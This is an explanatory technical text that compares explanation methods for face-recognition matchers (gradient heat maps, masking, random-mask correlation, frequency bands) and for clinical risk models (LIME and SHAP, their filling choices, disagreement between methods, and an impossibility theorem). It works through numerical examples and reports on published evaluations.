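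FGGB has a related problem because its weights always add up to s − t, the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, this is 0.06 for A and −0.10 for B. If all the gradient maps were identical, the whole face would be "similar" for every match and "dissimilar" for every non-match. Real gradient maps differ, but the more they overlap, the closer FGGB comes to showing only the match decision. This may be why Zhang and Günther found that FGGB's dissimilarity maps were largely missing for the genuine pairs they show. They attribute this to FGGB's sensitivity to the threshold. Their own method, FAME, uses no threshold and instead changes the image step by step to lower the score.

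### Why Grad-CAM suits face networks badly

Researchers have adapted Grad-CAM to face comparison by using the gradient of the similarity score instead of a class score. Grad-CAM then averages each channel's gradients over the whole grid. This averaging is a problem for face models but not for a standard ResNet classifier, which averages each channel over the grid anyway.

Face networks usually flatten the last grid instead, turning its channels and positions into one long list. A fully connected layer with a separate weight for every entry then converts the list into the embedding. This lets the network treat the same pattern differently in different places, which is useful because software aligns the faces beforehand so that the eyes are always in roughly the same position. For example, a filter that responds to dark curves might raise the score at an eyebrow and lower it at the mouth. Grad-CAM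 gives both places the same weight, so it can produce a blank map, as in the earlier 2×2 example.

HiResCAM does not average the gradients. If one fully connected layer follows the flattened grid and the gallery embedding is fixed, then a · b is a weighted sum of the probe's activations plus a constant, so Draelos and Carin's argument for classifiers also applies here. The result is exact for a · b but not for the cosine, which also divides by the lengths of the embeddings.

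Zhang and Günther also tested which pixels influence each grid cell in face networks, using a photograph of a face in profile. For each cell in the top row of a 7×7 grid, they altered the image in small steps to push the cell's activation towards zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a shallow network, the changed pixels lay roughly beneath the cell. In networks of 50 and 101 layers, they lay nearer the centre of the face. A Grad-CAM map from one of the deeper networks could therefore colour the forehead when the evidence came from the nose. Zhang and Günther show only one face, but the finding fits what we know about how far deep filters reach.

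Other methods weight the grids by how much they contribute to the similarity. *Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning* (2025) scores each channel by its contribution to the cosine or to the distance between the embeddings, and then adds up the weighted channels. *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (2019) goes further and links individual points in the two images. The idea is easiest to see if each embedding is just the sum of its grid cells. With two cells per image, the dot product is:

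(a₁ + a₂) · (b₁ + b₂) = a₁·b₁ + a₁·b₂ + a₂·b₁ + a₂·b₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the lists of channel values in the two cells. The term a₁·b₂ is the contribution from the first cell of one image and the second cell of the other. A map of these contributions could show that the nose in a frontal photograph was matched with the nose in a profile, which two separate heat maps cannot show.

### Hiding parts of the face

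Masking methods don't need gradients. They hide part of one image, run the matcher again and record the new score. In an example from Mery and Morris's *On Black-Box Explanation for Face Verification*, two photographs of Simone Biles score 0.5699. Hiding one eye in the probe lowers the score to 0.4226, and hiding one ear lowers it only to 0.5643. The importance of each part is the drop in score, which is 0.1473 for the eye and 0.0056 for the ear.

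The basic map hides one soft-edged circle of the face at a time, at each point on a regular grid, and records how much the score changes. A second version starts from a black image and reveals one circle at a time. The two versions can disagree when the face contains redundant evidence. Suppose either eye alone is enough for a score of 1. Hiding one eye changes nothing because the other is still visible, so the first map gives both eyes zero. Revealing either eye on a black image raises the score from 0 to 1, so the second map gives both eyes the maximum.

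The patch experiments described earlier suggest that faces often contain redundant information. Mery and Morris therefore also used "greedy" versions, which permanently hide or reveal the most important circle and then search for the next one. Once one eye is hidden, hiding the other lowers the score from 1 to 0. In the Biles example, greedy removal ran for eight rounds and greedy revealing for three. Their preferred map averages all four versions.

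Mery and Morris preferred their own method because it was stable and stayed on the relevant parts of the face, which is mostly a judgement of plausibility. When other explanation methods produced maps that missed the eyes and nose, they faulted those methods, but when their own method produced odd maps for an older, hand-designed matcher, they faulted the matcher. Both conclusions may be right, but the maps alone cannot show whether the method or the matcher is at fault.

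Knoche and Rigoll (2022) made the masking more systematic in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*. Their method, xFace, slides black squares of 7, 14 and 28 pixels across a 112×112 image, moving five pixels at a time. If hiding an area moves the two embeddings further apart, xFace marks the area as similar. If hiding it brings them closer, xFace marks the area as dissimilar. The final map combines the results from all three sizes of square.

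Knoche and Rigoll offer three variants of masking. The first compares each masked version of one image with the unmasked other image. The second compares it with every masked version of the other image and averages the results. The third masks the same place in both images, which makes sense only if both faces are frontal and well aligned. They found that the size of the masking square strongly affected the map, and that black squares gave a weaker map than grey, white or noisy ones.

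The mask's colour matters because no mask simply removes information. Zhang and Günther point out that a black square also adds sharp edges, which the network may respond to. Blurring adds no edges but may leave the information in place, since modern networks can recognise heavily blurred images.

### Random masks

S-RISE, which Lu and Ebrahimi proposed in 2023, hides many parts of an image at once. It adapts RISE, a method for image classifiers that applies random masks and weights each mask by the classifier's output probability for the masked image. For each of 1,000 random masks, S-RISE masks the probe, compares it with the intact gallery image and weights the mask by the similarity score. The heat map is the sum of the weighted masks. S-RISE then repeats the process with the gallery image masked instead.

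CorrRISE, from Lu and colleagues, replaces the weighted sum with a correlation. It has five steps:

1. Generate 500 random masks, each with ten square patches of 30×30 pixels on a 112×112 image. Patches may overlap, so a mask affects about half of the image on average.
2. Apply each mask to the first image and compute its similarity score with the intact second image.
3. For each pixel, calculate the Pearson correlation between its visibility across the 500 masks and the 500 scores.
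4. Put pixels with positive correlations in the similarity map and pixels with negative correlations in the dissimilarity map.
5. Repeat the procedure with the second image masked and the first intact.

The method masks only one image at a time because the network can match two unrelated faces if both have the same black patches. In the first version, each patch dimmed the image by a random amount. The later version, in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, uses completely black patches, which worked best among the fills tested, and 1,000 masks by default.

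For example, suppose there are four masks and three regions of the face. In the table, 1 means the region is visible and 0 means it is hidden.

| | Region A | Region B | Region C | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Mask 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Mask 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mask 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with score | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.00 | |
| Weighted sum (as in S-RISE) | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | |

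The average score is 0.5, so the four scores differ from it by 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3. Region A's visibility differs from its own average by 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying these pairs and adding the results gives 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.50. The Pearson formula divides this sum by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, which is √(1 × 0.26) ≈ 0.51, so the correlation is about 0.98. For region B, the sum is 0.15 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.10, and the correlation is about 0.20.

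Both methods rank the regions in the same order here, but the weighted sum has no natural zero. It gives region C a value of 1.0 because the region is visible in two masks, even though C has no linear relationship with the score. CorrRISE gives C zero, so it can separate regions that raise the score from regions that lower it.

A correlation measures how consistently the score changes with a region's visibility, not how much it changes. If the four scores were 0.503, 0.502, 0.498 and 0.497, the correlations would be the same, even though hiding region A would barely matter. A region can therefore be strongly coloured in a CorrRISE map even if hiding it could not have changed the decision.

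With 500 masks, a pixel that has no effect will typically still get a correlation of about ±0.045 (1/√500) by chance, and with 1,000 masks about ±0.032. CorrRISE puts every positive correlation in one map and every negative correlation in the other, so an irrelevant pixel can end up in either.

The first CorrRISE paper notes that the dissimilarity maps of matching pairs often concentrate on irrelevant backgrounds and on objects such as hats. Zhang and Günther argue that marking a background that doesn't influence the embedding is wrong. The fixed number of patches in each mask may contribute to this background marking. If every mask hid either the face or the background, but never both, the score would be high whenever the background was hidden, because the face would be visible. The background's visibility would then have a correlation of −1 with the score, even though the background doesn't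 affect the embedding. Ten scattered patches produce a weaker version of the same effect, since each patch that lands on the background leaves one fewer to cover the face.

### Explanations by frequency band

The methods so far show where the evidence is, so they can't show that a network relies on something spread over the whole face, such as fine skin texture. In *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, Huber and Damer (2024) divide the image by level of detail instead. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine edges and texture.

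The method removes one band of frequencies from both images, converts them back into ordinary pictures and recomputes the similarity score. The size of the change in the score measures that band's influence. Unlike CorrRISE, the method alters both images. It does not change their average brightness.

For example, suppose a pair scores 0.60. Without the low frequencies it scores 0.30, without the middle band 0.55, and without the high frequencies 0.65. The absolute changes are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, so the low band gets 75% of the influence and the other two get 12.5% each. The result is a bar chart instead of a heat map. A second version of the chart keeps the signs and would show that the high frequencies lowered the score.

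Huber and Damer intend these charts to supplement heat maps. A forensic examiner can compare an eyebrow in two photographs by eye, but can't easily do the same with a frequency band. The charts may be more useful for studying a matcher as a whole. *Frequency Matters* (2025) averages the importance of each band over many images and compares the averages between ethnic groups and between models, including some that the researchers deliberately biased by training them on unbalanced data.

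Huber and Damer cite earlier research that found that image networks use high-frequency patterns people can't perceive. They also cite an argument by Ilyas and colleagues that an explanation of a model that relies on such patterns cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. If a face matcher relies on them, a heat map could correctly highlight the eyes and still mislead an examiner, who would assume that the network had used the shape of the eyes.

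### Access, cost and randomness

The methods an examiner can use depend largely on what the face recognition product reveals. The table gives the number of passes needed to make maps for both images in a pair. For masking methods, the counts exclude the two passes for the original images.

| Method | Access needed | Network passes | Random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per image | No |
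| xSSAB | Gradients, embeddings and threshold | 1 forward and 1 backward per image | No |
| FGGB | Gradients, embeddings and threshold | 1 forward per image, plus 1 backward per dimension | No |
| Mery and Morris | Scores | 1 forward per grid point, repeated in each greedy round (probe only) | No |
| xFace | Scores or embeddings | 2,260 forward | No |
| S-RISE | Scores | 2,000 forward | Yes |
| CorrRISE | Scores | 1,000 forward (2,000 in the later version) | Yes |
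| Frequency bands | Scores | 1 forward per band per image | No |

Huber and colleagues found that xSSAB took 0.24 seconds per map and xFace about 12 seconds on the same computer. Twelve seconds is a long wait at a border gate but not in a criminal investigation. FGGB probably saves less computation than one would expect from a gradient method, because a straightforward implementation needs 512 backward passes per image for an embedding of 512 numbers, while CorrRISE needs 500 forward passes. Ozturk and colleagues cite xFace's 2,260 passes as a drawback compared with their own patch-based matcher.

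As in medicine, the gradient methods usually cannot be used on a closed commercial product. The masking methods need a product that accepts altered images and returns scores. The xFace variant that compares every masked version of one image with every masked version of the other requires about 438,000 comparisons. This is quick with access to the embeddings, but hardly practical if each score has to be requested separately. If a product returns only "match" or "no match", small masks may never change the answer, in which case the map will be blank.

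S-RISE and CorrRISE draw new random masks on each run, so their maps can differ between runs. Reusing the same random seed can prevent this, but the maps then agree only because the masks are identical. Running either method several times with different seeds would show an examiner which parts of the map depend on which masks were drawn.

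## Feature scores for models that read patient records

A clinical risk model uses named variables, such as age, blood pressure and lactate, so an explanation can give each variable a score. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP, which change values in a patient's record, rerun the model and calculate the scores from the changes in its output. Their general forms, like the masking methods for face matchers, need only the model's outputs.

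### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates the model near one patient with a formula simple enough to read:

1. Make many copies of the patient's record and change some of the values in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real patient and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
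4. Fit a linear model g with only a few variables by minimising Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the risk model. The coefficients of g are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They argue that such lists would expose faults that accuracy tests miss, and cite a dataset in which patient ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis.

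The scores can depend heavily on the width of the neighbourhood. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.7 if creatinine is above 2 mg/dL and 0.2 otherwise, and a patient's level is 1.9. With equally weighted copies of the patient's record at 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3, the best-fitting line rises by 0.75 per mg/dL. With copies at 1.80, 1.85, 1.90, 1.95 and 2.00, every output is 0.2 and the slope is zero.

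Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the patient. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing users the result. In the creatinine example, the wrong explanation would score better on this check. The flat line fits its copies perfectly, while the sloping line explains only 75% of the variation in its own. But the flat line doesn't show that a slightly higher creatinine level would more than triple the predicted risk.

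*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) adds that LIME's scores do not sum to the difference between the patient's prediction and a baseline. A reader therefore can't add up the scores to check whether the list is complete.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and its scores do have this property. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The variables are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for the patient and its average prediction.

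For example, suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death on average and 60% for an elderly patient with high lactate. Knowing only her age would raise the prediction from 10% to 20%, and knowing only her lactate would raise it to 30%. If age is added first, it contributes 10 percentage points and lactate contributes the other 40. If lactate is added first, it contributes 20 and age contributes 30. Averaging over the two orders gives age a score of 20 points and lactate 30. The scores add up to 50 points, the difference between her predicted risk and the average.

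The general formula for variable i is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of variables, S runs over every subset of the variables that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the variables in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the variables in S come before i. In the example, both fractions are 1/2.

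Lundberg and Lee show that, for a given v, only these scores satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up correctly, a missing input must get zero, and a variable's score must not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof does not specify how to calculate v, and the choice of method matters a great deal.

The exact formula takes a lot of computation, because 30 variables have about a billion subsets. One shortcut is to reveal the variables one at a time in random orders and average the changes each one makes. Another, Kernel SHAP, works like LIME, but it weights each altered copy by how many variables keep the patient's values, rather than by distance. With four variables, copies that keep one or three values get a weight of 0.25, and copies that keep two get 0.125. With these weights, the linear fit gives the Shapley values.

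Many risk models add up the outputs of a large number of decision trees, and exact feature scores can be calculated faster for these models. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reduces the number of steps from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of leaves per tree, M the number of variables and D the maximum depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 30 variables, the number of steps falls from about 7 trillion to 230,000. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which presents the method as TreeExplainer, reports that it consistently outperformed alternatives on 21 measures, including on a dataset of patients with chronic kidney disease.

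### How often clinical papers use them

SHAP is much more common than LIME in recent reviews, although many clinical studies use neither. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found explanation methods in 22 studies, about a third of those it covered; 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found an explicit approach to explanation in only 16 of 169 studies. Seven of these used SHAP, two of them together with LIME. Palliative care studies more often used general rankings of variable importance. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that 61 of 121 studies used some explanation method; 45 used these rankings, nine used SHAP and one used LIME.

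*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care* counted 64 sepsis studies with explanations, most often from SHAP. Most of these studies ranked the variables across all patients instead of explaining individual predictions. Such a ranking can mislead clinicians treating a particular patient. For example, lactate may be the most important variable overall but contribute nothing to the prediction for a patient whose lactate is average.

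### Filling in the absent variables

Most models can't run with a variable missing, so to calculate v(S), the software has to fill in the variables outside S. The two common methods are independent and conditional filling. Independent filling takes the missing values from other patients, regardless of this patient's known values, and produces what are called marginal or interventional Shapley values. Conditional filling uses values that are realistic given the patient's known values.

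Suppose that a record contains two flags, one for high creatinine and one for a low kidney filtration rate. The flags always agree, and each is present in half of patients. The model reads only the creatinine flag and outputs its value, 1 or 0. For a patient with both flags, the average outputs are:

| Known flags | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
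| Creatinine only | 1 | 1 |
| Filtration only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only in the third row. Independent filling ignores the filtration flag when it fills in creatinine, so the average stays at 0.5. Conditional filling uses the fact that a patient with one flag always has the other.

With independent filling, the creatinine flag adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and the filtration flag adds nothing, so the scores are 0.5 and 0. With conditional filling, whichever flag comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, the difference between the patient's output and the average output.

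Independent filling shows which inputs the model's calculation uses, while conditional filling shows which facts about the patient would help someone predict the model's output. The filtration flag plays no part in the calculation but predicts the output as well as creatinine does. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that a variable the model does not use always gets a score of zero with independent filling, but may get a non-zero score with conditional filling.

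Comparing several models shows what each approach can detect. These four give the same output for every real patient, because the flags always agree:

| Model's output | Independent filling: creatinine, filtration | Conditional filling: creatinine, filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine flag | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Filtration flag | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Average of the two flags | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
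| 1 only if both flags are present | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Independent scores can distinguish the first three models from one another, while conditional scores cannot distinguish any of the models, so independent scores are better for checking which flag a model uses. But computing them requires running the models on records that have one flag without the other, and no patient has such a record. The data does not determine what a trained network should output for these records, yet that output affects the score.

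*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which two inputs are always equal. Changing the model only where the inputs differ can change its independent scores without changing any prediction on real data.

Researchers still disagree about whether SHAP should use conditional averages or assume that variables are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional averages but proposed assuming independence to make the calculation easier. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that assuming independence was conceptually right and the original definition was wrong. Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, as described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). They objected that assuming independence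 tests the model on unrealistic inputs and can give highly correlated variables implausibly large scores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions, including that the conditional one needs a further model of how the variables are related.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between independent and conditional scores depends on their purpose. For applicants who wanted to know why a model had made a prediction, independent scores were better at showing how to change it. In a study of gene activity, conditional scores recovered more of the relevant genes when the model used only a few from a correlated group. Independent scores therefore suit a hospital auditing a model, while conditional scores suit a researcher looking for signs of disease.

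Readers need to know which version of SHAP values a paper reports. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the software for tree models, use independent filling by default, but describes the choice of version as unsettled. The *shapr* (2025) software offers the conditional version.

Neither version identifies a cause of disease. In the example, kidney damage produces both flags. Deleting the creatinine flag from the record would change the model's output from 1 to 0 but would not affect the patient's kidneys. Conditional filling gives the filtration flag credit only because it is associated with the creatinine flag. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measures of importance need causal context. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds this context from a diagram of causes and effects, but its scores still explain the model's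 prediction, not the illness.

Treating the two flags as a single variable, "kidney function", removes the ambiguity in this case because its score is 0.5 with either kind of filling. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this approach by proving that scores for single variables can fail even on very simple functions with one correlated group, while scores for groups can succeed. However, a group score doesn't show which flag the model uses.

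### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees looked mainly at which variables ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

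Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement. Four compare the top few variables in two explanations by which variables appear, their ranks, their signs, or both ranks and signs. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of variables. The researchers then tested six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on non-clinical data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and everyday photographs.

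For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Agreement was higher on which variables made the top five, but this means little because two random top-five lists drawn from only seven variables would share 3.6 on average, an agreement of 0.71. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than 10% of the top words. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

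Some of this disagreement reflects the earlier distinction between a gradient and a contribution, so neither method is necessarily wrong. Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to the risk for each year of age, and a patient is 65, the average age in the data. Her LIME score for age is the slope, 0.02. Her SHAP score is 0.02 × (65 − 65) = 0, because her age does not move her predicted risk away from the average. Krishna and colleagues' results on the defendants' data fit this account. The two methods that measure slopes, plain gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), agreed with each other. So did the two that measure contributions, Gradient × Input and integrated gradients. But the two groups disagreed with each other.

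This distinction can't explain every conflict, and practitioners had no reliable way to resolve conflicts between explanations. In a separate study, 25 people with experience in academia or industry compared pairs of explanations for the same defendant. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how they resolved disagreements, participants described arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option, so its popularity may partly be due to habit.

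*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could help if it produces simpler models, but agreement alone isn't evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can be wrong in the same way.

### Reruns and retraining

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so its scores can change between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to this sampling noise, but *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes LIME as unstable and reports running it 20 times on each case to get consistent explanations for a clinical neural network. Averaging 20 runs reduces random error by a factor of about 4.5 (√20), but it can't correct a badly chosen neighbourhood.

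Kernel SHAP scores vary between runs when the method samples only some of the feature subsets. The exact tree version gives the same scores each time if the model, patient and background data stay the same. Even repeatable scores may be uncertain, because the background patients are a sample. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* points out that neither shapr nor a similar package, xplainfi, gives confidence intervals with proven coverage for conditional importance scores.

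As with heat maps, faithful scores may have to change after retraining. If creatinine and filtration carry the same information, one training run might produce a model that uses creatinine and the next a model that uses filtration, with identical predictions. Independent filling would move the whole 0.5 from one flag to the other, while conditional filling would give each flag 0.25 both times. The change in the independent scores would be faithful, but a clinician could easily mistake it for a change in medical knowledge.

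### The impossibility theorem

Clinicians and researchers often want to use a score to predict what would happen if a variable changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, later published in *PNAS*) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail completely at this.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. As with integrated gradients, completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, which here is its average output over a set of baseline data. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, a linear method gives each variable the score its own function would get alone.

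Suppose a user wants to know whether the predicted risk rises or falls as a patient's temperature increases from its current value. The user looks at the temperature score and applies any decision rule. Sensitivity is the rule's rate of correct answers when the risk rises, and specificity is its rate when the risk falls, each for the worst-case model. The theorem states:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

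Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the score is guaranteed to beat it.

A patient's SHAP score does not determine whether the predicted risk rises or falls near that patient's values. In a model whose only variable is temperature, the score is the patient's risk minus the average risk. If the risk is 0.6 for this patient and 0.25 on average, the score is 0.35. The risk could be rising or falling at the patient's temperature, because the risks at other temperatures can be set to keep the average at 0.25. The general proof uses the same method with many variables. It fixes any behaviour near the patient and then adjusts the model far away until the score takes any chosen value.

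Very low and very high body temperatures are both dangerous, so a good model might give a patient at 34°C a high risk and a large positive temperature score. Warming the patient slightly would lower the predicted risk, so a clinician would be wrong to read the positive score as meaning that a higher temperature raises the risk. Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise research on cancer trials for treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on survival. A score of zero doesn't generally mean that the output is insensitive to the variable.

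The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- **The variable and the baseline.** The variable must be able to move continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline data must include values outside that neighbourhood. Temperature and creatinine levels usually meet this condition. The proof is for continuous variables, so it doesn't directly cover yes/no flags.
- **The range of possible models.** The model must come from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with different straight-line segments elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

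The result is also a worst-case one, showing that misleading models exist but not that training on hospital data will produce one. It concerns small changes to a variable, so it doesn't refute SHAP as a way of dividing up the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They used five datasets of named variables, such as credit applications and the ages of shellfish, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks from different random starting points, took 20 examples and changed one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, then checked whether the scores predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on named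 variables, but every method did about as well as guessing on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about small changes by changing the variable and rerunning the model. A clinician could enter 35°C in place of 34°C and read the new risk. This takes few runs for one variable, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of variables that can change together. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which small changes to 10 variables matter, with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. If variables are correlated, changing one on its own may again describe a patient who could not exist.

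### When scores are informative

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond the prediction itself. From the prediction alone, a user can rule out every model that would have given this patient a different prediction. The explanation is informative if it rules out enough of the remaining models to reduce the set's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels.

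By this standard, SHAP with independent filling is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, because they can add tiny branches that fit any other patients without changing this patient's scores. SHAP becomes informative when the trees have a fixed maximum depth, because the scores fix the model's average output and a small tree has fewer ways to fit other patients without changing the scores.

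Gradients, too, are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but they are informative if they are limited in both size and how quickly they can change. If only their size is limited, a gradient can still be informative when it comes with a guarantee that it changes slowly for inputs similar to the patient's record. A software supplier could in principle provide this guarantee with the explanation.

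SHAP scores can be correct and still be uninformative in the sense Günther and colleagues use. They consider models that add up a separate function for each variable. For these models, SHAP recovers exactly what each function contributes to the patient's prediction, compared with that function's average, but it is still uninformative if the functions can be arbitrarily complicated. A clinician can use the scores to break down this patient's prediction, but they don't show how the model would treat anyone else.

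The theorem's reassuring result for shallow trees covers only single trees. Popular clinical models combine hundreds of shallow trees, and their sum can behave like one deep tree. Günther and colleagues also note that a dishonest provider can manipulate many explanation methods, so a variable's low score does not prove that the model ignores it.

### Tests on hospital records

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested explanations on MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of hospital records. They trained three neural networks for each of three tasks, which were predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). They then explained the networks' predictions on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

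They scored faithfulness by removing variables. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability after removing the variables the explanation ranks as important, and sufficiency is the drop after removing the unimportant ones. The overall score is comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). If removing the important variables lowers the probability by 0.4 and removing the unimportant ones lowers it by 0.1, the score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

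| Method | Beat random scores | Beat SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | – |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The attention method, from Chefer and colleagues, works only on the two networks that use attention, so it had six combinations.

SHAP did better here than in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, where it was close to guessing. This test removed variables, which is a large change, much like the comparison with an average patient that SHAP makes. Bilodeau and colleagues instead made small changes around the actual value. SHAP may therefore be reasonably good at showing which variables matter to a prediction but poor at showing what a small change in one of them would do.

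LIME's poor result may partly reflect the settings. Fan and colleagues gave it 200 altered copies per explanation, while Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one of their timing examples. Some of the networks were also weak. One predicted length of stay correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 58–59% for the other two.

Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and they recommend against both for deep clinical models. These running times are a good reason not to use either method to audit a whole hospital population. But explaining one patient's prediction would take about 8 seconds with SHAP and 2 with LIME, which is fast enough for most decisions on a ward. The timings don't apply to the fast tree version of SHAP, because the study tested only neural networks.

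## Testing face heat maps

Researchers test face heat maps by removing pixels and checking how the matcher's output changes. Fan and colleagues tested explanations of hospital predictions in a similar way, but removed variables instead of pixels.

### Deletion and insertion tests

In a deletion test, a researcher blanks an image's pixels a few per cent at a time, starting with those the heat map ranks highest, and records the matcher's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Researchers usually summarise the test by the area under the curve of these outputs, and a smaller area is better.

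For example, suppose a genuine pair has a similarity score of 0.9, and two methods produce different maps for it:

| Pixels removed | Score with map A | Score with map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Area under the curve | 0.525 | 0.675 |

The area under the curve between two steps is the step width times the average of the two scores. For map A, the total is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.525. For map B, it is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.675. Map A is better because removing its top half lowered the score more. Both curves start and end at the same values, since the intact and blank images are the same for both maps.

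In an insertion test, the researcher starts with an image that shows little or nothing and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. A faster rise in the model's score gives a larger area under the curve, which is better. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both the insertion and deletion tests for image classifiers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes their insertion test as starting from a blurred copy of the image and their deletion test as setting pixels to zero. The choice of fill can affect the result because blanked pixels may themselves disturb a network.

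The insertion and deletion tests can disagree about the same map when a face contains redundant evidence. If either eye alone is enough for a match, a map that ranks the left eye first and the right eye last scores very well on insertion but very badly on deletion. In the deletion test, the right eye preserves the match almost to the end.

Researchers also differ in what they measure. Ozturk and colleagues track the similarity score. In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi track accuracy, the share of pairs the matcher judges correctly. Accuracy changes only when a pair's score crosses the threshold, so if the threshold is 0.3, a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 has no effect on it.

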